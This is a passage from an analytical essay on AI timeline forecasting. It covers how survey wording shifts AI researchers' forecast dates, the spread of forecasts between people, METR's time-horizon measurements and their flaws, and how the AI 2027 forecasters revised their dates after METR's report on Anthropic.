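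The same gap appeared with another model. Epoch AI's Direct Approach, published in 2023, estimates the required computation from how language models improve with scale instead of from biology. Hadshar found that its default inputs gave a median of 2036, while the superforecasters' figures for spending and algorithms moved the median to 2065 and gave a 53% chance of TAI by 2070. The tournament's experts gave a 16% chance when asked directly, but their figures gave 65% when entered into the model. With either model, people can answer questions about computation without accepting that enough computation will produce TAI.

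Some teams in the tournament cited Cotra's report and Karnofsky's forecasts as reasons to expect AI sooner, but most superforecasters evidently did not adopt the report's date for TAI. Hadshar calculated the model's results only after the tournament, so the superforecasters never saw what their own inputs implied and could not reconsider the inputs or the model in response. The 31-point gap therefore measures disagreement with the model, but it is little evidence of how strongly seeing the model's results would influence a forecaster.

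### How much the wording moves the date

The largest surveys of AI researchers come from AI Impacts, a research group that asked nearly the same questions in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The surveys include randomised experiments that show how much wording alone can change the dates researchers forecast.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) reports the 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Some of them forecast when unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, which the survey called "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI). Others forecast when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply, called "full automation of labor" (FAOL). An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so the two dates should be close. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047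 and of FAOL by 2116.

The gap of 69 years is similar to those in other surveys, which were over 60 years in 2016 and 2022 and 56 years in the latest one. But the names alone may not explain these gaps. Before the FAOL question, respondents had to forecast the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then think of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. As in the experiments on fault trees, naming specific cases may have brought obstacles to mind. Only the HLMI question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Grace and colleagues also suspect that some people thought of physical work, or of employers actually adopting AI, only when they read about occupations.

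The other experiment varied how respondents expressed their forecasts. Half gave the year by which a milestone would have a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of happening (fixed probabilities). The other half gave the probability that it would happen within set periods, such as 10, 20 and 40 years (fixed years). The 50% date for HLMI was 17 years away in the fixed-probabilities group and 34 years away in the fixed-years group.

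*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) presents the raw answers before any curve-fitting, and they show the same thing.

| Milestone | Median answer for "when will the chance be 50%?" | Median answers for "how likely is it by then?" |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 20 years | 30% in 20 years, 50% in 40 years |
| FAOL | 70 years | 2% in 20 years, 10% in 50 years |

People asked when there would be a 50% chance of HLMI typically said in 20 years, but people asked for the chance of HLMI within 20 years typically said 30%. The tendency to split probability equally between options doesn't explain this gap well. People given a fixed year have only two options, "by then" and "later", so the tendency should pull low probabilities up towards 50% and make their near-term forecasts earlier, but their forecasts were later. AI Impacts combines the two formats with equal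 weight because nobody knows which is more accurate.

These effects are as large as many of the changes people might attribute to Cotra's model. If a researcher asked readers of the report to name a year and non-readers to give a probability, the readers could appear to have timelines 17 years shorter even if the report hadn't changed their views. Any comparison between one survey's HLMI date and another's date for full automation has the same problem.

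The choice of which date to headline can hide this disagreement. Adamczewski looked at 20 articles that cited the 2023 survey and found seven that reported either date. Six gave only the HLMI date, one gave both, and none gave only the date for full automation. A reader of those articles would see 2047 repeatedly, although every mention came from the same survey and half of that survey's evidence supported a much later date. Adamczewski prefers to combine the two questions, which gives a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103.

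### Medians from 2016 to 2026

With the definitions kept apart, the main series look like this. The columns show when people made their forecasts.

| Forecasters | Level of AI | 2016 | 2019 | 2020 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | HLMI | 2061 | 2060 | – | 2060 | 2047 | 2042 | – |
| AI researchers | FAOL | 2138 | – | – | 2164 | 2116 | 2098 | – |
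| Tournament superforecasters | Advanced AI (four tests) | – | – | – | 2060 | – | – | – |
| Tournament experts | Advanced AI (four tests) | – | – | – | 2046 | – | – | – |
| Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel | AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | – | – | – | – | – | – | 2050 |
| Metaculus | First general AI system | – | – | 2062 | 2040 | – | – | 2032 |
| Cotra | TAI | – | – | 2050 | 2040 | – | – | – |

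The 2016 estimate that FAOL was 122 years away comes from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). *Forecasting AI Progress* describes a 2019 survey in which a separate team asked 289 researchers about human-level machine intelligence, again with both question formats. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, AI Impacts collected the newest answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations, had a response rate of 10% and analysed 1,580 responses. Its researchers thought people at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the venues from which the survey drew its sample.

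The panel figure is from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), which uses a demanding definition of AGI, under which AI must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The figure is conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, and the panel's median probability of that was 80%. If half of that 80% falls before 2050, the chance of AGI by then is only 40%, so an unconditional median would be later. The superforecasters' conditional median was 2047.

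Researchers outside the community that discussed Cotra's report had similar medians long before most of them could have heard of it. Their median dates for HLMI were 2061 in 2016, 2060 in 2019 and 2060 in 2022, and Hadshar lists another survey from 2018 with 2068. The agreement came from combining the answers of hundreds of people with very different views, many of them from the same two conferences. If four dates this close had come from Cotra's readers, someone might easily have attributed the agreement to her model.

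Metaculus forecasters are harder to classify, because many of them probably knew the report. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) gives the site's 2020 median for the first general AI system as 2062. By early 2022, the date for what appears to be the same question was 2052, the year in Cotra's model. The median had fallen to 2040 by the end of October 2022, and Metaculus's list of questions showed October 2032 in July 2026. The move to 2052 is consistent with forecasters anchoring on the model, but anchored forecasters should not have passed that date so quickly. They might instead have been following Cotra's own revision to 2040, although that can't explain the move to 2032.

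More recent forecasts by individuals in the community give even earlier dates. In *My AI Opinions*, the blogger at Astral Codex Ten gives a 50% chance by 2034 of AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. His adjusted version of Cotra's spreadsheet gave about 2065 for TAI. The definitions differ, and the spreadsheet result was never his full opinion, but he has plainly moved away from it. He bases the newer forecast on measured trends in AI capabilities rather than on the computation AI systems need.

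### The spread between people

Views outside the community vary very widely, which the medians don't show. Among researchers who gave a year for a 50% chance of HLMI in 2023, the 15th percentile was 7 years away (2030) and the 85th was 50 years away (2073). For full automation, the same range ran from 20 to 200 years. Adamczewski also combined the tasks and occupations questions and found that a quarter of the experts put the chance of automation by 2048 below 1%, while a quarter put it above 60%.

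Surveys before 2020 found large differences too. In 2016, respondents from Asia expected HLMI in 30 years and those from North America in 74. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) describes a poll of Fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence about when superintelligence would arrive. No respondents chose the next ten years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years, and 25% said never.

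No comparable sample exists for the community around Cotra's report. The nearest thing from before 2020 is a 2017 exercise at the Future of Humanity Institute, in which eight people gave median dates for AGI between 2024 and 2079. Without the earliest and latest, the medians ran from 2032 to 2054, a range of 22 years, while the middle 70% of AI researchers in 2023 covered 43 years. The definitions differ and the 2017 group had only eight people, but the comparison suggests that some groups in this community had fairly similar timelines three years before the report came out, so Cotra's model can't have caused that similarity.

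After the report, the dates published by its close readers ranged from 2030 to about 2060, a spread of about 30 years. The dates from all eight people in 2017 spanned 55 years, or 30 without the one person who said 2079. Neither group was a random sample, so these figures can't show whether the spread changed.

The tournament measured spread before and after people exchanged arguments. For the date of advanced AI, the standard deviation of individual medians fell by 38% among the superforecasters and rose by 35% among the AI experts. On the question about Bostrom, it fell by 42% for the superforecasters and roughly tripled for the AI experts. Only five to nine AI experts answered these questions, so one person changing their mind could have produced the increase. The superforecasters' convergence is more reliable, but teamwork, shared evidence and the scoring rule could each have caused it,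 with or without Cotra's report.

Individual forecasts can be wide even when a group converges. At the end of the tournament, the superforecasters' typical 90% range for advanced AI ran from 2035 to 2120. The middle half of Cotra's 2020 distribution covered roughly 50 years, while the more recent forecast in *My AI Opinions* puts half of its probability in the 18 years between 2027 and 2045. Some of this narrowing is expected as the date gets closer, because someone who expects something within ten years has less room to be wrong on the early side.

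Outside the community, opinion in 2025 and 2026 remained divided. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from leading companies and universities. The researchers generally agreed that AI could come to improve itself recursively but disagreed about when, and the academics were more sceptical of explosive growth. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian news article, reports an October 2026 survey of 103 AI researchers by the publication Cybernews. It found that 22.3% thought AGI already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years, 19.4% expected it in three to five years, and 3.9% thought it impossible. The sample is small and the article gives little detail on how Cybernews chose it, but the respondents disagreed too widely for a shared model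 to have created a consensus among them.

Researchers also disagree about what will determine when AGI arrives. In the Cybernews survey, 52.4% said that AGI would need a fundamental breakthrough, and only 19.4% said that current methods were enough. In 2023, AI Impacts asked how the past decade's progress would have changed with half as much of each of five inputs: researcher effort, the fall in computing costs, work on training data, funding and better algorithms. Respondents thought computing costs had mattered most, but gave substantial weight to all five. Grace and colleagues took this as evidence against the common view that cheap computation is the main driver of progress. Whatever effect Cotra's model had on debates on LessWrong, most of the field had not come to see computation as the only thing worth forecasting.

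The one direct question about perceived agreement comes from AI Impacts, which in 2023 asked 671 researchers how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about when HLMI would exist. Of these, 44% answered "not much", 46% "a moderate amount" and 10% "a lot". Even with dates this scattered, nearly half of any group could reasonably count themselves near the middle of the distribution, and so close to the typical view. The answers therefore don't by themselves establish a false-consensus effect. Testing for one would require comparing each person's own date with their estimate of everyone else's.

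### Why the model's effect cannot be isolated

Cotra published her draft in September 2020, a few months after GPT-3 came out. A forecaster who moved from 2070 to 2050 that autumn could have been responding to either the draft or GPT-3. The tournament ended on 31 October 2022, and ChatGPT came out a month later, during the follow-up survey. By the time AI Impacts ran its 2023 survey, GPT-4 was also out and governments had begun to debate AI regulation.

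The AI researchers' HLMI date moved by only one year between 2016 and 2022, a period that included GPT-3 and Cotra's report. It then moved 13 years earlier in a single year. This is evidence against the report having had a large effect on the wider field, unless that effect cancelled out some other change. It is much weaker evidence about the report's effect on people who read it.

Comparing how far the two groups' dates moved doesn't isolate the effect of Cotra's report. Between 2020 and 2022, Cotra's median moved ten years earlier and the Metaculus median 22 years earlier, while the outside researchers' date barely changed. The difference of 10 to 20 years would measure the report's effect only if both groups would otherwise have reacted equally to the same news. People who regularly discuss timelines probably reacted more strongly to GPT-3 than researchers who thought about the question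 once, for a survey. Cotra's own revision also can't be an effect of first reading her report.

Many of the surveys also drew a fresh sample each time, so a change in the median can reflect a change in who answered. AI Impacts recruited from two publication venues in 2022 and six in 2023, though Grace and colleagues found that this had no notable effect on opinion. The 2019 survey recontacted 49 people who had answered in 2016. Following the same people removes the sampling problem, but it doesn't show which of two events in the same few months changed their answers.

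A study of Cotra's report would have had to start before September 2020. She was already showing drafts to reviewers that spring, so researchers could have started then. They could have recruited people who planned to read the report and asked each for a full probability distribution, using one definition of TAI and one question format, and a list of the factors that mattered most. They could then have randomly chosen half to get the report immediately and half to get it a few weeks later. Both groups would have been following the same news, so any consistent difference between them before the second group got the report would have been the report's effect. Comparing the groups would have shown whether the report changed the width of individual distributions, the spread of medians across forecasters, or the range of factors they listed.

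If median dates have a standard deviation of 20 years, such a study would have needed about 250 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a five-year shift. Recording everyone's timeline beforehand would reduce this to about 90 per group, if people's first and second answers have a correlation of 0.8. Detecting a 20% fall in the spread would take about 160 per group. Across two groups, these totals are well above the 91 forum users who completed the deference survey, but far below the thousands who have answered AI Impacts surveys.

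## Task-length measurements and AI 2027 as later reference points

Cotra now works at METR, which tests AI models, and at least two of her 2026 forecasts start from its data. Many other forecasters build on the same data. METR's "time horizon", the length of task that an AI model can complete, now plays much of the role that biological anchors played in the early 2020s. Unlike biological anchors, the time horizon is a measurement, and forecasters build their own forecasting models on it.

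### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, it pays skilled professionals to do most of the tasks against the clock and takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the task's length. AI models then try the same tasks, several times each, and METR fits a curve to each model's results:

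chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs to complete a task, and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The model has a 50% chance of success when t equals h, so h is its 50% time horizon. Its 80% time horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β). If h is 12 hours and β is 0.6, the model succeeds 50% of the time on 12-hour tasks and 80% of the time on tasks of about 1.2 hours. These horizons describe how hard the tasks are for people, not how long the model works on its own.

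Plotting the time horizons of successive models gives a doubling time. METR first estimated it at seven months. After METR revised its tasks in January 2026, the forum post *METR Time Horizons* put recent growth at about 10x a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months.

### Forecasts that build on METR

The most prominent user of these data is the AI Futures Project, the group behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*. Its model originally used time horizons to estimate when an "automated coder" would arrive, meaning AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for its arrival from late 2029 to mid-2028. Three of their four reasons were METR's revised tasks, its results for new models, and a faster doubling time based on both. The fourth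 was how impressive they found the new model Claude Opus 4.6, which they also expressed in METR's unit, by lowering the 80% time horizon an automated coder would need from three years to one.

In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that this method had "huge weaknesses". Nobody knew which time horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does. They added two other methods, one based on how much AI speeds up programmers and one on revenue.

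In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra recalls basing her forecast for the end of 2026 on the leading model's time horizon of about five hours. The long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours by December, and she raised this to 24 in case growth had sped up. Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours within two and a half months of the earlier model's release.

In November, METR published a different kind of evidence, an estimate of how much faster Anthropic was improving its models. The next day, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) used the estimate to argue that a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. Four days later, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) moved the AI Futures Project's forecasts to 2027.

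| Forecast | What it takes from METR | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra, time horizon at the end of 2026 | A starting value and the long-run trend | An increase from just under 20 hours to 24 |
| *METR Time Horizons*, median of three years to AGI | Recent growth of 10x a year | An expected slowdown in 2026 or 2027 |
| Kokotajlo and colleagues, April, automated coder | Time horizons and their doubling time | The time horizon an automated coder needs |
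| Lifland and colleagues, August, automated coder | Time horizons, for one of three methods | Speed-up of programmers, and revenue |
| Cotra, November, superintelligence | The estimate for Anthropic | The assumption that acceleration compounds |
| Lifland and colleagues, November, superhuman AI researcher | The estimate for Anthropic | Several extrapolations and their earlier model |

These six forecasts come from only three authors or teams, all using one organisation's data. Epoch AI's chart *METR Time Horizons* also takes its values directly from METR's analysis, so seeing the same trend on both sites is not independent confirmation.

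### When the shared source changes

On 3 March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its curve-fitting. A penalty term had made every curve slightly too shallow, which raised the 50% time horizons of the strongest models. METR (2026) reported in a post on its modelling assumptions that the fix lowered recent values by up to 20%. A 20% cut is 0.32 of a doubling, so if time horizons double every four months, extending the trend from the latest model would give a date less than six weeks later.

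The correction affects the listed forecasts differently. Cotra's 24 hours would fall to about 19 if her starting value fell by the full 20%. The AI Futures Project set its requirement for an automated coder at the 80% level. The correction generally raised 80% time horizons, but it raised those of earlier models most, which would slow the trend slightly, so the net effect on that forecast could go either way. The April update, which came a month after the correction, moved the median about a year and a half earlier and does not list the correction among the reasons.

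METR's change of tasks in January mattered much more, because it altered the doubling time. Going from an 80% time horizon of 1.2 hours to a working year (about 2,000 hours) takes 10.7 doublings. That is 59 months at the AI Futures Project's old doubling time of 5.5 months, and 43 at Kokotajlo's new value of four months. Lowering the requirement from three years to one shortens the forecast by only about six more months. The project's real model is more complicated, but an error in the doubling time would affect every forecaster who extrapolates over ten doublings.

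METR has little data on the long tasks that matter most. The current task set contained 228 tasks when METR (2026) released it. Of these, 31 would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of those. None is longer than 30 hours, and METR calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable. If METR leaves out the publicly available tasks, about 15% of the total, the time horizon of Opus 4.6 falls from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. The drop equals about three months of progress, and a handful of research engineering tasks account for nearly all of it. Allowing for errors in the task lengths could lower the standard estimate by 25–40%, though METR warned readers "not to over-anchor on these numbers".

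Outside critics had noticed the same problem earlier. *How to game the METR plot* pointed out that in 2025 the leading models' time horizons lay between one and four hours, a range with only 14 tasks. One of the measurement's main authors, writing for METR (2026), agreed that many people overstate its precision and draw conclusions the evidence does not fully support. All forecasts in the table based on time horizons inherit these errors.

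### One report, many revisions

METR's study of Anthropic had a faster effect than any single change to the time horizons. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR staff worked with the company's internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times as fast. They attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research.

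Lifland and colleagues turned this into a speed-up of 1.7x due to AI, which is close to 2^0.8. The same calculation gives 1.2x at the low end of METR's range and 2.4x at the high end. Three months earlier, the chance of 1.7x by November was below 4% even in the most aggressive version of their model. In August, Kokotajlo had given a 50% chance that a superhuman AI researcher would arrive before 2029. This means an AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers. By 10 November, everyone who wrote the post thought it would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development, and they named METR's report as the main reason.

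The project publishes its forecasts every few months, so anyone can see how far its members changed them. No such record exists for most readers of biological anchors. But it is hard to judge from outside whether the members changed their forecasts too much. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Like the report's readers, Cotra had not seen the unredacted version. Anyone could open Cotra's spreadsheet in 2020 and change the inputs, whereas readers of METR's report, as Rodriguez noted in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, have to trust METR's judgement on the central question, which is deference even if they follow every published step.

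Lifland and colleagues used several methods, which gave medians for the superhuman researcher from February 2027 to the middle of 2028. However, several of these methods start from METR's report, which relies on Anthropic's data, and others extend self-reported figures from Anthropic or AI users. Their agreement is therefore weaker support for 2027 than the number of methods suggests.

Some of the information was already public. Anthropic's documentation for an earlier model, Haiku 5.5, had given a speed-up of 1.7x, while METR's figure on the same index was 1.9x with unreleased models included. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz made only minor changes to his own view after the report, and in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* he was surprised that so many people were surprised. In a later post, *Quickly, There’s No Time*, he put the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 at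 somewhat under 50% and worried that others were overreacting. People may have revised their forecasts because METR confirmed a company's claims about itself, which is real evidence, or because METR's report was the one everybody was discussing. Both probably happened, and their published dates don't distinguish between the two.

Not everyone accepted the finding. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* (2026), by a writer who works at OpenAI, describes a "cascade of reaction" online but also names sceptics at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Some objected to the missing evidence, and others argued that Anthropic's growth came from spending on computation. METR was confident that faster growth in computation was not the cause.

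### The year in the title

*AI 2027* describes AI taking over its own development during 2027. Its title gives anyone who hears it a numerical anchor, whatever the authors believed. A co-author later explained in a forum discussion that 2027 was Kokotajlo's median when they started writing. By publication in April 2025, his median was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. They kept 2027 because rewriting a nearly finished draft would have been a lot of work and because the scenario was meant to represent the view of Kokotajlo, who still considered 2027 plausible.

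A scenario writer who picks the single most likely year will also tend to pick one earlier than the median. Kokotajlo later published a forecast for AI as good as top experts at nearly all cognitive tasks. Its probability peaked in 2028, but the median was 2030, and he gave only a 27% chance of arrival by the peak. Many news outlets nevertheless reported 2027 as a precise prediction. One forum user feared that if 2027 passed uneventfully, the public would dismiss the authors as always wrong.

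That loss of credibility may be a bigger danger than anchoring. At the wheel experiment's index of 0.36, changing the year in AI 2027's title to 2031 would move readers' medians by about a year and a half. The authors didn't stay anchored to 2027, since they had moved their medians later before METR's report led them to move back.

The AI 2027 scenario has also become a benchmark for measuring progress. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that progress on quantitative measures was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, which would put its takeoff between late 2027 and the middle of 2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo later raised the figure to about 75%. Counting from the scenario's publication, that pace would put takeoff between roughly August 2027 and November 2028, without allowing for slower growth in computation and staff. In November, Lifland and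 colleagues described the acceleration at Anthropic as five months ahead of the scenario. These assessments are compatible because the first covers many measures and the second covers only the speed-up from AI. But a reader who remembers only "behind" or "ahead" is still judging progress against the scenario.

Critics of the forecast behind the AI 2027 scenario, including the blogger titotal in 2025, focused on its accelerating curves. Suppose the first doubling of the time horizon takes four months and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the last. Any number of doublings then takes less than 4 / (1 − 0.9) = 40 months in total. Going from 1.2 hours to 2,000 hours takes 27 months. If today's time horizon were sixty times shorter, at just over a minute, it would take 33 months. The assumed curve therefore affects the result far more than the starting measurement does.

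One critic argued on a forum that two such accelerating terms almost entirely determined the forecast's result, and that the forecast should have shown this prominently. He also said it double counted, because it cited the recent speed-up in METR's data as support for an accelerating trend and separately assumed that AI was already speeding up research, which could explain the same data by itself. An author replied that every timeline forecast needs intuitive estimates, that publishing a model makes them visible, and that more rigorous work would probably have reached similar conclusions about 2027. He added that many of the simulations contained no explosive growth, and that their 90th percentile for superintelligence was after 2100. This is a fair answer to the charge of false certainty, but it doesn't address the complaint that readers thought the result came from data when it came from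 an assumption.

### Evidence from other sources

The best way to check a shared source is against evidence that doesn't rely on it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports how often the company's agents complete real research tasks unaided. Between March and October 2026, their success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data from OpenAI and Google to argue that METR's tasks, and the well-known forecasts based on them, greatly overstate what AI can do in real work.

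Fitting METR's curve to OpenAI's four percentages, with each range represented by its geometric midpoint, supports part of his argument.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% time horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| 80% time horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The October figure of 2.2 hours is far below the 12 hours that METR measured for a model released in February. But the 50% time horizon doubled about every five months, not much slower than on METR's tasks. The 80% time horizon hardly moved, which fits Naam's observation that growth at that level was slow. This is a rough calculation from two points a month, and the 80% figures are well below the length of the shortest tasks in the data. Still, it suggests that people who quote METR's trend and people who reject it may both be describing OpenAI's results correctly, at different levels of reliability.

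METR's own work has moved in Naam's direction. On 20 November it published an update with longer and more open-ended tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models asked to design new AI evaluations produced none that METR's staff considered useful, and they did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The original measurement didn't cover this kind of judgement, so the update widens the range of reasons its users will consider.

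Other commentators start from the economy. Hanania, in *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think*, prefers market indicators to capability graphs, and the Forecasting Research Institute's panel still had a conditional median of 2050 in June 2026. Sceptics can share sources too. Hanania reproduces Naam's main chart to show that capability graphs can mislead, so the two are not separate confirmations. The AI Futures Project also used revenue, and found in August that its dates hardly changed when it added the new methods. This supports those dates only mildly, because the same people chose the assumptions for each method.

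### Wide timelines and stated deference

Forecasters who think the evidence can't settle the date recommend wide timelines. They argue that well-informed people persistently disagree, so anyone with a narrow forecast must be nearly certain that equally capable people are wrong. Even Kokotajlo, who is known for early dates, gave an 80% range from 2027 to beyond 2050 in his forecast with a median of 2030. He put 28% on the current US presidential term, 35% on the next, 13% on the one after and 24% on everything later. Someone who hears only "2030" learns almost none of this and could take it to mean 2029 to 2031. Stating the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles would help, although one forum user doubted that most of his friends could make sense of three numbers.

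To tell whether forecasts share a source, listeners need to know where each one came from. Wide forecasts don't solve this problem, because a hundred people can adopt the same wide distribution. The 2022 post *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* gives some sample answers. One person might say she spent half an hour putting her own numbers into the biological anchors model and got 2030, but hasn't checked its assumptions. Another might say he defers to Cotra because she seems to have thought about it most, and a third that he has no view and doesn't know whom to trust. The post also advises people who ask for a date to ask how the other person arrived at it.

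A commenter there recalled that in 2018 more than a dozen people told him AI would soon pass a certain threshold. They had heard this from clever people they trusted, and those he managed to question traced it to Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind. The prediction came true about a year later. The dozen people had added no evidence to Hassabis's claim, but he was right, and a listener who ignored them all because they shared a source would have been wrong.

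Separating one's own view from deference is harder than these examples suggest. Another commenter warned that when someone says AI is a certain number of years away for technical reasons, the listener may believe she is weighing those reasons when she is really trusting the speaker, who also chose which reasons she hears. To avoid deference cascades, one forecaster publishes probabilities close to what he would believe without deferring, such as a 50% chance of fully automated AI research within five years. He says that accounting for other people's views makes his forecast somewhat wider and its median later.
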